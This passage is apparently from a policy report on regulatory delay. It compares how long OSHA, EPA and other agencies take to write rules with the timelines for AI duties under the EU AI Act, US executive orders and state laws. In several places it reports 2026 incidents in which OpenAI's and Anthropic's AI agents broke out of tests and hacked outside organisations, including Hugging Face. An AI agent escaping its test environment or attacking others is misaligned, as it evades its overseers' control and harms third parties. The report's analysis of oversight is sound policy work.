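The quickest standard took 15 months. It set or tightened exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk. Some studies, including the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*, leave lawsuits out of their measurements. That is reasonable for judging how an agency works, but the rule gave workers who breathed those contaminants no lasting protection.

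OSHA is slower than most agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) cites Gersen and O'Connell's average of 511 days for a federal rulemaking. Atherley treats figures like this as the time from proposal to final rule, which took OSHA 39 months. The average also varies widely by agency. Rulemakings without a deadline averaged 400 days at the Department of Agriculture and 817 at the Department of Health and Human Services.

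Deadlines seem to help a little. Gersen and O'Connell found that rules with a statutory deadline arrived around 100 days sooner, other things being equal. In GAO's sample, the nine standards with a timetable set by Congress or a court took an average of 55 months, and the other 49 must have averaged about 100. But Congress had also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps, such as inviting comments on a proposal, so the timetables do not explain the whole difference.

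### How often agencies meet their deadlines

Estimates of how often agencies finish rules on time vary widely. The table includes two earlier counts. Atherley cites one by the advocacy group Public Citizen, and the Congressional Research Service cites one that GAO made in 2005.

| Who counted | Which deadlines | Share met |
|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | 159 rules with statutory deadlines in 2011 | 22% |
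| GAO | 338 actions required under the Clean Air Act | 24% |
| Gersen and O'Connell | Rules with statutory deadlines, 1988 to 2003 | 27% |
| Atherley | 2,684 statutory deadlines, 1995 to 2014 | 47% |
| Atherley | Just under 600 deadlines set by courts, same years | Nearly 80% |

Atherley's figure for statutory deadlines is higher partly because he counted leniently, for example by treating a temporary rule as meeting a deadline. He also had to leave out about 1,600 deadlines with unclear or unreliable records. The share met would be 29% if agencies missed all of those deadlines and 67% if they met them all.

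Agencies met more than 70% of their 188 deadlines in 2000 but less than 35% of their 180 deadlines in 2011, so the number of deadlines doesn't explain the misses very well. Many of the 2011 deadlines came from two large new laws, on health insurance and banking, and required agencies to build programmes from nothing. Writing the first set of rules for frontier AI would be more like the work agencies faced in 2011 than in 2000.

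The Department of Commerce, which would write the rules under the FRONTIER Act, did a little better than average, meeting between 52% and 66% of its deadlines in each presidential term from the late 1990s to 2012. However, much of the department's rulemaking concerns fisheries, where its staff revise familiar rules year after year, so this record is weak evidence of how quickly it could write rules on AI.

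### Hazards that waited for a rule

The 1970 Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants and limit each one with an "ample margin of safety". Once EPA listed a pollutant, it had 180 days to propose a limit. If it was unsure what limit to set, it could avoid the deadline by leaving the pollutant off the list. The required margin made EPA more hesitant, since some cancer-causing pollutants have no known safe level, and a strict reading might have required factories to emit none at all.

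In 1990, Congress wrote the list of pollutants itself, and GAO counted 187 on it in 2012. EPA no longer had to prove that a listed pollutant was dangerous before regulating its sources. It could base the first limits on what pollution controls could achieve, and it had to review those limits at least every eight years. EPA officials told GAO that the new law gave them clear requirements and deadlines they had lacked.

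EPA still missed the deadline for 256 of the 338 Clean Air Act actions that GAO checked in 2005, but it had completed most of the 338 by then. The new law therefore did more to get rules written than to get them written on time. Its main advantage was probably that Congress had already decided which pollutants belonged in the class, leaving EPA to decide what factories had to do about them.

These rules may be a useful precedent for AI. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) searched all federal agencies for case studies relevant to advanced AI. EPA scored highest, and among its rules, the standards for hazardous air pollutants scored highest. The ranking identifies rules worth studying but does not endorse them as models.

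Fine dust from sugar, plastic or metal can explode, and OSHA has never finished a general standard for it. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended a rule after explosions in 2003 killed workers at several plants. Two years after the recommendation, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. OSHA began work on a standard in 2009 and dropped it in 2017.

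OSHA can penalise employers for a hazard before it has written a specific standard, because American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure people. It used this duty against Walmart after a crowd of about 2,000 shoppers trampled a worker in 2008. But OSHA has to show that the industry already recognised the hazard, and its officials told GAO that such cases take a lot of staff time and may be impossible when a hazard is just emerging. A general duty of care for AI developers would have the same weakness if it covered only recognised hazards, because new models keep creating new hazards.

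### Why rules take so long

OSHA needs unusually strong evidence to win in court. In 1980, the Supreme Court struck down its new limit on benzene, a carcinogen, because OSHA had not first found that workers faced a "significant risk" under the existing limit. OSHA must also show that each industry can meet a new standard technically and financially. Its staff visit workplaces to find out, generally only where the employer agrees. The law that created OSHA also requires judges to examine its evidence more strictly than most agencies' evidence.

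Some of the experts GAO interviewed thought that losing in court had led OSHA to try to make its standards impossible to challenge. OSHA officials denied this, but said the 1992 decision on air contaminants had discouraged them from combining many standards in one rule, which would have been the fastest way to update old ones.

Congress and the White House impose other requirements. OSHA must estimate the costs and benefits of every significant standard. If a standard would affect many small businesses, OSHA must consult a panel of them first, which adds about eight months. If OSHA needs to survey an industry, designing the survey and getting White House approval takes at least a year.

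White House review can delay a rule past a deadline set by Congress. A 1984 hazardous-waste law required EPA to issue standards for certain underground tanks by March 1985. EPA missed the deadline, and a federal judge held in 1986 that the White House could not use its review to delay such a rule beyond a statutory deadline. The 1984 law set at least 44 deadlines for EPA in all (Mastrodimos 2023, *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*).

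When a regulator is short of staff, one urgent rule takes people away from the others. OSHA usually assigns about five people to a standard. In the late 1990s, it assigned nearly 50 of its standards staff, half of its economists and seven or eight lawyers to an ergonomics rule meant to prevent injuries from lifting and repetitive work. That was enough people for about ten ordinary standards, and several other projects stalled.

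OSHA published the ergonomics rule in November 2000, a year after proposing it, and Congress cancelled it a few months later, after the presidency changed hands. The rule was one of many that agencies rushed to finish in President Clinton's last months. *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O'Connell, 2008) recalls that this rush drew heavy criticism. A change of government can also stop a rule before it is final. The head of OSHA typically serves about three years, so an average standard needs the support of two or three successive heads with different priorities.

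Business opposition also slows rules, though its effect is hard to measure. In *Why OSHA Can't Regulate*, the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, blames OSHA's slowness on 30 years of attacks by companies, conservative think tanks and members of Congress. GAO could not confirm or reject this explanation. Revae Moran, who led the GAO study, said in *A delayed process*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, that nobody had documented why the scaffold standard took 19 years.

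Legislators also choose dates without knowing how much work a rule will take. Many statutory deadlines fall 12 to 24 months after a law passes, but the average rule takes 511 days after the agency has drafted a proposal. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days, about a third of that average. An agency that expects to miss its deadline regardless has less reason to hurry.

Politics affects which deadlines agencies take seriously. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of laws passed from 1995 to 2014, found that Congress was more likely to set rulemaking deadlines when one party controlled both chambers and the White House. The study predicted that those deadlines would also work better, because agency leaders would share the legislators' aims. If so, a deadline for AI rules set in 2027 by a Democratic Congress for a department run by President Trump's appointees would be less reliable.

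### Court orders

The leading case on suing an agency for delay is *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*, known as TRAC, which the federal appeals court for Washington DC decided in 1984. Campaigners wanted the communications regulator to decide whether AT&T had to repay customers for alleged overcharging. The court set out six considerations for judging whether an agency has taken too long:

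- the time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason";
- any timetable set by Congress helps to define what is reasonable;
- delay is less tolerable when it affects health than when it affects only money;
- an order may hold up more important work at the agency;
- the court should consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly;
- the agency need not have acted in bad faith for its delay to be unreasonable.

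The court then declined to order an immediate decision, despite a delay of about five years, because the regulator assured it that it was moving quickly. But the judges kept the case open and required the regulator to report on its progress and say when it expected to finish.

Courts have been tougher when lives were at stake. In 1983, the same court ruled that three years was too long to leave workers exposed to ethylene oxide, a dangerous sterilising gas, and gave OSHA 30 days to propose a standard. OSHA published the proposal that April and the final standard in June 1984. In 1992, after a delay of almost six years, the court gave OSHA a few months to finish a standard on cadmium, a toxic metal. OSHA issued it that September.

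But the test is so flexible that lawyers find it hard to predict who will win. The Congressional Research Service cites a survey of decisions which found that courts often lose patience after two or three years, which would be a long wait for an AI rule.

A missed statutory deadline makes a lawsuit easier, although courts disagree about how much. The federal appeals court that covers California has held that judges must order an agency to act if it has missed a deadline set by Congress. Judges in Washington DC still weigh the six considerations. In one case there, the drug regulator admitted repeatedly missing a 180-day deadline for deciding on generic drug applications, but the court refused to help the company that sued, because moving one application to the front of the queue would only push the others back. A campaign group based in California could usually sue there, where a missed deadline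 for AI rules would count for more.

A court can order an agency to write a rule but cannot decide what goes in it. It can enforce only actions the law requires, so nobody can sue over the delay if the statute provides that an official "may" issue a rule. The person suing also has to show that the delay harms them personally, which could be difficult if the rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened.

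OSHA's standard on hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical dangerous to inhale, shows that a court order can work well but can take years to get. A union and Public Citizen asked OSHA for an emergency limit in July 1993. OSHA refused but promised an ordinary rule, then let the project languish. The petitioners sued in 1997 and lost. A second lawsuit succeeded in 2002, and the two sides agreed on a timetable for a proposal by October 2004 and a final rule by February 2006. OSHA met both dates, issuing the final rule within about three years of the settlement and more than 12 years after the petition.

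The chromium case fits Atherley's finding that agencies meet nearly 80% of court deadlines. That figure probably overstates the effect of a judge's order. Two agencies, EPA and the Department of the Interior, faced more than 500 of the roughly 600 court deadlines, so the mix of agencies differs from the mix facing statutory deadlines. Agencies also often help negotiate the court's date once they know how much work remains, which they can rarely do when Congress sets the date. Still, Atherley found that the same offices usually complied much better with court deadlines than with statutory ones.

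### Default rules

A default rule takes effect automatically when the agency is late, so a lawsuit is mostly unnecessary. The best-known example is in the same 1984 waste law that set the deadline for underground tanks. Congress banned land disposal of untreated hazardous waste in stages, starting with solvents and dioxins in November 1986, followed by a second group of wastes in July 1987 and all remaining listed wastes in three batches between August 1988 and May 1990. If EPA set a treatment standard for a waste, companies could still bury it once it met that standard.

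If EPA had missed a date, factories would have had wastes they could not legally bury and few other places to send them, so industry had a strong reason to want the rules finished. EPA published the rule on solvents and dioxins the day before the first ban was due, and it issued the standards for the final batch in May 1990. It gave extra time for some wastes that the country did not yet have enough capacity to treat.

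EPA was less punctual where the penalty was weaker. If a standard for the batches due in 1988 and 1989 was late, the statute imposed only some conditions on disposal until a full ban took effect in May 1990. EPA left some wastes in those batches without a standard until then. Under the same statute, EPA therefore missed its deadline for the tanks, which carried no automatic penalty, partly missed the deadlines with a mild penalty, and largely met those backed by a full ban. The tasks were not identical, but this is fairly good evidence that the size of the penalty matters.

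Congress used a different default in a 1990 law on food labels. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not issue final rules within 24 months, its own proposed rules would become binding. The FDA, which habitually missed deadlines, largely met this one. In a law on transport spending, Congress instead held back part of certain offices' budgets until they issued a rule.

A default works best when nobody with influence over the agency would prefer it to the real rule. The default ban on land disposal put pressure on industry, but a campaigner who wanted the ban would have gained from delaying EPA. If the default is weak, companies that prefer it will try to stop the agency from finishing the rule. If the default would cause chaos, companies may reasonably expect Congress to postpone it, as California did with its deadlines for strengthening hospitals.

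Making the agency's own proposal the default avoids some of these problems, since the agency will normally have proposed something it considers workable. But the proposal then needs its own deadline, because there is no default if the agency never publishes one. OSHA spent more than half its rulemaking time on the stage before a proposal.

### Interim rules, emergency rules and borrowed standards

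An agency can sometimes issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. To skip the usual comment period beforehand, the agency needs either permission from Congress or "good cause". A deadline alone is not good cause, but courts have accepted a very tight deadline combined with a complicated statute. Interim rules suit a subject where knowledge is changing quickly, because the agency can impose a duty early and correct it later. However, the agency may have little reason to revisit a rule that is already binding.

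OSHA can also issue emergency standards, which take effect on publication. It must replace them with permanent standards within six months. OSHA must first show that workers face "grave danger" and that the emergency standard is necessary. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or cancelled all or part of five. One of those five lowered the limit for asbestos. OSHA estimated that it would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court considered the projection too uncertain to prove a grave danger within six months.

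OSHA did not use the power again until 2021, when it issued two emergency standards on COVID-19. The Supreme Court blocked the one that required large employers to have workers vaccinated or tested. An AI regulator with a similar power might face the same difficulty OSHA faced in the asbestos case, because its evidence would also be mostly projections.

The agency that regulates mines has done better. From 1987 to 2012, it issued five emergency standards, and nobody challenged them in court. Its rules face less demanding court review. It also deals with a single industry and must inspect every mine at least twice a year, so it already has much of the evidence it needs when an emergency arises. Regular access to AI developers' systems might help an AI regulator in a similar way.

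Congress can also save time by letting an agency adopt standards that already exist. When it created OSHA in 1970, it gave the agency two years to turn existing federal and industry standards into law without the usual procedure. OSHA drew on about 200 industry standards, so employers had binding requirements almost from the start. But the law did not require OSHA to update them, and most had never changed when GAO checked in 2012.

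For AI, a legislature could adopt parts of the EU's code of practice or the strongest measures in developers' own frameworks as a first set of duties. Those measures would probably be out of date within a year or two, so the law would need an expiry date or a default rule to make the regulator replace them.

### The case against deadlines

The main argument against deadlines is that they produce worse rules. Gersen and O'Connell link deadlines to greater use of interim final rules, so fewer people can comment before a duty binds them, and they warn of lower-quality decisions. Atherley cites research that associates deadlines with poorer economic analysis and a greater risk of mistakes in carrying out a rule. Some of these problems can cause further delay, because a court can send a badly reasoned rule back to the agency.

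Deadlines also lead agencies to move staff away from rules without deadlines. That is useful if Congress has chosen its priorities well, but the most urgent rule may concern a hazard that nobody had noticed when the law passed. A study of the food-label law found that its default rule led the FDA to neglect other duties, leave decisions to junior staff and rush some scientific questions. EPA officials told GAO that court deadlines made it hard for the agency to follow its own plans. If an AI regulator spent its first year on a licensing scheme ordered by Congress, it might have nobody free to write a rule after an unexpected incident.

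These costs have to be weighed against the modest benefit of about 100 days that Gersen and O'Connell measured. A 2012 paper that Atherley mentions argues that deadlines actually make delay worse, because agencies facing them set unrealistic targets and then miss them. But deadlines would have failed only if agencies finished later than they would have without one, and missing an optimistic target does not show that.

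The objections are strongest against short deadlines with no extra money. Congress could give an agency more staff along with a deadline, and the court in the generic-drug case suggested more resources as a remedy. Congress could also set separate dates for the proposal and the final rule, so that delays show up early. Both steps would reduce the pressure to skip analysis in the last few weeks before a deadline, though neither would guarantee a good rule.

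### How to find out whether deadlines work

Comparing rules with and without deadlines can mislead because Congress tends to set deadlines for important rules, which may attract more staff but also more opposition. For a better test, Congress could randomly assign early deadlines to some of the rules under a law that requires many similar ones. Researchers could then compare the results with those for the rest.

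Researchers would need to measure how long it takes before a duty can be enforced, including any time in court. They should also record how many rules courts strike down, how many the agency has to correct within a few years, and whether the agency's other rules slowed down. If rules with early dates became enforceable sooner, survived in court as often as other rules and did not delay them, deadlines would have shortened the wait without obvious harm to the rules.

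One agency's record would be too small to show whether deadlines make courts more likely to strike down rules. If courts normally strike down 10% of rules and deadlines double that to 20%, researchers would need about 200 rules with deadlines and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OSHA issued only 58 significant standards in 30 years. Researchers would have to combine data from many agencies, which differ in ways other than their deadlines.

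A cheaper study could start with the 1984 waste law, which set EPA at least 44 deadlines, some with automatic penalties and some without. It could compare how late EPA was on each kind and how the resulting rules fared in court. Similar comparisons would be easier if agencies recorded exactly what each deadline required and when they did it. Atherley found that the federal government's public list of planned rules does not record this systematically.

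## How long AI classifications have taken to become rules

Governments began putting AI models and systems into legal classes in 2023, so there is now a short record to compare with those of older regulators. California had the shortest wait, about three months from signing its law to an enforceable duty. In the EU, the wait will have been four years for companies that build AI into products such as medical devices. The US government abandoned two federal rules before developers had to comply with them.

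The table shows the time from the day each class became law to the day a regulator can penalise a breach. Dates after early December 2026 could still change.

| Class | Became law | Duty due | Enforceable | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developers, California (SB 53) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 3 months |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, EU | 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
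| Large frontier developers, New York (RAISE Act) | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | About 12 months |
| Developers subject to audits, Illinois | By November 2026 | 2028 | 2028 | More than a year |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk, EU | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 24 months |
| The same, if on sale before 2 August 2025 | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | 36 months |
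| Models trained with very large amounts of compute, South Korea | January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | At least 24 months |
| High-risk uses, EU | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2026, now 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 40 months |
| High-risk products, EU | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2027, now 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 48 months |
| Models above 10^26 operations, US reporting rule | 30 October 2023 | 28 January 2024 | Never | None |
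| Weights of advanced closed models, US export rule | 15 January 2025 | 15 May 2025 | Never | None |

### The EU's high-risk systems

The high-risk class in the EU's AI Act covers AI for listed sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. It also covers AI that protects the safety of products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Although the class depends on what a system is for rather than how capable the model is, it is the best example so far of how an AI duty can be delayed after the law has defined the class.

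The Act itself requires risk management, sound training data, record-keeping and human oversight, but companies were supposed to get the details from harmonised standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had to write.

According to a timeline from the Council of the European Union, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. It later extended this to August 2026, the month when the first duties would begin. The timeline projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of that year. Even if the two bodies had met the August deadline, companies would have had almost no time to apply a standard before they had to comply.

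In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work by dropping the final formal vote on any standard that did well in its public consultation and leaving the comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. Like the emergency procedure for California's five-foot rule, it shortened the last stage after earlier stages had taken most of the time.

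The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must also review a finished standard before it can have legal effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 as the adoption date for one standard, which covers only quality management, and 14 October as the date it takes legal effect. If those dates are right, the standard will have legal effect about 41 months after the original request and ten weeks after the duties should have started.

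The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They were due on 2 February 2026, and Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* describes this as the second missed deadline. Officials wanted more time to address comments. Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that a draft appeared on 19 May. The Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). If the duties had begun on time, a company unsure whether its system was high-risk would have had only a draft to consult.

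The Commission had already proposed a postponement in November 2025. The start date would have depended on whether the standards and assessment bodies were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for high-risk obligations, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which companies can plan around and nobody can delay by working slowly on a standard. But the duties may again take effect before the standards are ready.

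The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the August deadline. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due. The Commission's draft guidelines had already used the later dates in May, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

The delay permanently exempts some products. A system lawfully on the market before the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same model. A company that starts selling a job-applicant screening tool in November 2027 could therefore still be selling unchanged copies in 2035 without meeting the duties. Under the original timetable, it would have had to launch the tool before August 2026 to qualify for the exemption. The exemption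 will probably matter less for software that companies revise often, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule, although the document explaining them was also late. The Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025, and the Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports that the Commission had also issued guidelines explaining which developers had to comply. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reports that Google and OpenAI agreed to sign the code and Meta refused. Meta still had to comply with the Act.

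The Commission could not fine anyone in the first year of the rules. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says the AI Office spent that year helping developers comply and collecting information from them. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but most of those models will have few users by then.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require safeguards, restrict or recall models, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But it explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that informal technical talks remain its first choice and that it holds the new powers in reserve.

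The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their extra duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies by 1 September.

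In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents broke out of tests and hacked outside organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, though perhaps not until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

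Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face breach. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the incidents instead as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

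The timing could also help OpenAI, because the Hugging Face breach happened in July 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for anything it did before August. If a court agreed, the year without fines would have protected OpenAI from a penalty for one of the most serious incidents so far.

Staffing may also slow enforcement. In a report cited by Lawfare, Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The preamble to the amending law says the Commission should give the Office enough permanent technical staff, but the law sets no number.

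### Two American rules

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make developers report on any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests. In January 2024, the White House said the department had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to compel reports from leading developers. A permanent duty to report still needed a rule.

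The department published its proposal on 11 September 2024, more than seven months after the 90 days had run out. It would have required developers to report every quarter. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and it never became final.

The department had 131 days between its proposal and the change of president. Gersen and O'Connell found that federal rulemakings took 511 days on average, and at that pace the department would have finished in February 2026. To have much chance of finishing in time, it would probably have needed to publish the proposal in the first months after the order.

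Five days before Trump took office, the same department published a rule on AI chips that also controlled exports of model weights, for closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Export-control law let the department skip the comment stage, so this rule was final from the start. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first compliance date, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule, and its officials had been told not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

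The faster procedure got the export rule published under Biden, but the new administration could still cancel it. The department has continued to use that procedure. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 it issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The department can evidently write binding rules quickly when it has the legal authority and political support.

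### The states and South Korea

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. Those duties were fairly familiar to large developers, since most already published safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives developers about a year to comply.

Duties that need outside assessors take longer. Tam gives 2028 as the start of the Illinois audits, and California has set dates of 2028 and 2029 for its schemes to approve verification organizations and register auditors. The assessors have to find customers and staff, and the state has to decide who qualifies. It is too early to know whether the states will meet these dates.

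South Korea's AI Basic Act became law in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It imposes safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute but left the threshold to a presidential decree. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations and had the decree ready when the law took effect, although choosing one number is much easier than writing a set of safeguards. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so developers should face none until 2027 or later.

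### What separates the quick cases from the slow ones

Duties set out in full in a statute have taken effect more reliably than duties that waited for an agency's rule. California's took effect on schedule, while the US reporting duty, which needed an agency rule, never did. But legislators postponed the EU's high-risk duties even though these were also written into the law. Even when a statute sets out a duty in full, companies may not be able to comply easily until others have done work that the duty depends on.

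Reliance on outside standards seems to be an important source of delay. The EU's code of practice was about ten weeks late, while the high-risk standards missed their first deadline by well over a year. The Commission ran the drafting of the code itself, but the standards depended on agreement among the members of CEN and CENELEC, which the Commission could not force by setting a deadline.

The number of firms and regulators probably matters too. The Commission could write to most of the relevant general-purpose developers in a few weeks, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that only the Commission's AI Office enforces the Act against them. Far more companies make high-risk systems. National authorities supervise most of these companies, and several member states had not named their authorities by early 2026.

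The EU's ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent is an exception, because it could affect many companies but took only four months. It came in the same amending law that postponed the high-risk duties. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still in draft when it took effect on 2 December, with comments open until 8 January. Legislators evidently didn't think companies needed final guidance before they had to stop selling such systems.

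This suggests that the kind of duty also matters. A company can obey a ban on a harmful product by withdrawing it, but a company that has to show that its training data are good enough, or that its staff can properly oversee a system, needs to know what standard to meet. Fewer reputable people also oppose a ban when the product is a tool for making sexual images of strangers.

Political change best explains the American failures. Both rules came from the executive branch, so a new president could abandon them without Congress. A statute would have been harder to remove, but it can still be amended, even without a change in leadership. The EU amended its AI Act under Ursula von der Leyen, the same Commission president who had proposed it.

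These cases are too few to prove any of this. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover only about half a dozen. The features also tend to occur together. California's law was self-executing, covered few companies and needed no outside standards, so nobody can tell which of the three made it quick. Some waits may also be short partly because legislators allow less time for duties that require little.

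The two parts of the EU's AI Act are the most useful comparison, because the same legislators passed them on the same day. But the high-risk duties differed from the other part in their standards, their enforcers and the number of companies covered, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the delay. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU still postpones the duties again, late standards will seem more likely to have been an excuse for the earlier delay than its cause.

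### Whether the EU was right to postpone

When it proposed the postponement in 2025, the European Commission warned that missing standards, guidance and national authorities would greatly raise the cost of complying. Parliament and the Council accepted this reasoning. A company that designed its own checks in August 2026 might have had to replace them once the standards arrived. Doing the work twice might have driven a start-up out of the market, though large companies could afford it.

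Some companies could not have complied. Certain high-risk systems need a certificate from an independent assessment body designated by a national authority. Without enough designated bodies, a company with a safe product could not have sold it legally. A careless company might have ignored the law, since some countries had no authority to catch it.

The argument against postponing the duties is that everyone involved had years to prepare. The Commission asked for the standards more than three years before the duties were due, and member states had two years after the Act became law to prepare their authorities. The Act also let the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards did not arrive, but the European Parliament and Council say these were late too. Public bodies and standards committees missed their deadlines, and the people the duties were meant to protect, such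 as job applicants and patients, had to wait longer for that protection.

The delay may also make the next deadline less believable. Companies that spent money preparing for August 2026 saw competitors gain by waiting, as happened with California's hospitals. The amended Act gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after they are sold. That is only three months before the first duties begin, and there is no automatic consequence if the guidance is late.

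As a compromise, the EU could have started the high-risk duties on time and postponed the fines, as it had done for general-purpose models and as South Korea did for its whole law. Companies would have begun keeping records and assigning people to oversee their systems, and regulators would have seen which duties caused problems. The EU could still have postponed the certificates, since companies cannot obtain them until the bodies that issue them exist. The main drawback is that companies would have faced legal uncertainty for another year or more, and careful companies would have spent more than others.

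By July 2026, some postponement was probably right, because the necessary bodies and standards would not be ready within six days. Postponing every high-risk duty was harder to justify, because some duties, such as ensuring that a person can stop an automated system, can do some good before a European standard is finished.

The amending law makes it easier to find assessors. For 18 months, it lets bodies that already certify products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions. That permission ends in January 2028, six months before the product duties begin. Bodies that want to continue will need full designation by then, and some national authorities were late in starting work.

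## What delay costs and what it buys

The most obvious drawback of delaying a rule is the harm that the rule would have prevented in that time. Job applicants in the EU, for example, will wait 16 months longer than planned for protection against careless screening software. The Los Angeles fires were a far worse case of preventable harm during a delay. Delay has at least three other drawbacks, which are easier to overlook.

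A hazard can come to include cases that lawmakers did not have in mind when they classified it. For example, the Hugging Face break-in fell outside Karnofsky's two duties, which concern malicious users and thieves. A regulator who had spent two years perfecting rules for those two threats would have had to start again.

Delay also makes practices harder to change. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. A month after it detected the intrusion, many were still waiting to move to more secure environments, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A company that had isolated its workloads from the start would still have needed the monitoring, but it would not have had to move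 the workloads later.

The last harm from delay is false reassurance. Customers and legislators may assume that a model with an official label is under some kind of control, even if the label imposes no obligations. This effect is hard to measure, and its size will remain a guess until someone surveys companies on whether they relax their own checks on a model once a developer or government has classified it.

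### Rulemaking speed and model speed

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) gave a cybersecurity rating of High, and OpenAI's rating rose to Critical 208 days later. If a regulator had started writing a rule on the day of the High rating and met the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline, it would have finished 28 days before the Critical rating but 24 days after OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers. At the federal average of 511 days, it would have finished in July 2027.

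The regulator could have started earlier, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex*, the system card for a previous model, had predicted that models would cross the High threshold "in the near future". A law could require the regulator to begin drafting each tier's duties when a model reaches the tier below. That seems safer than relying on developers' forecasts, since a developer that wanted to postpone regulation could stop publishing them.

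Longer delays look worse. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every four months, it would double about eleven times in the three years and seven months that California's board took after its first deadline. The table shows how much task length would grow during three delays, at that pace and at a slower one.

| Delay | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
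|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 511 days | 18 times | 5 times |
| 3 years and 7 months | About 1,700 times | About 70 times |

These figures are only an illustration. Researchers dispute the doubling time, and a model that can work 70 times longer is not necessarily 70 times more dangerous. Doubling every four months over OSHA's average of seven years and nine months would give growth of about ten million times, which is too implausible to justify extending the curve that far. But even at the slower pace, a rule written for one year's models may apply to very different ones when it takes effect.

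### Whether a tier rule would have stopped the July break-in

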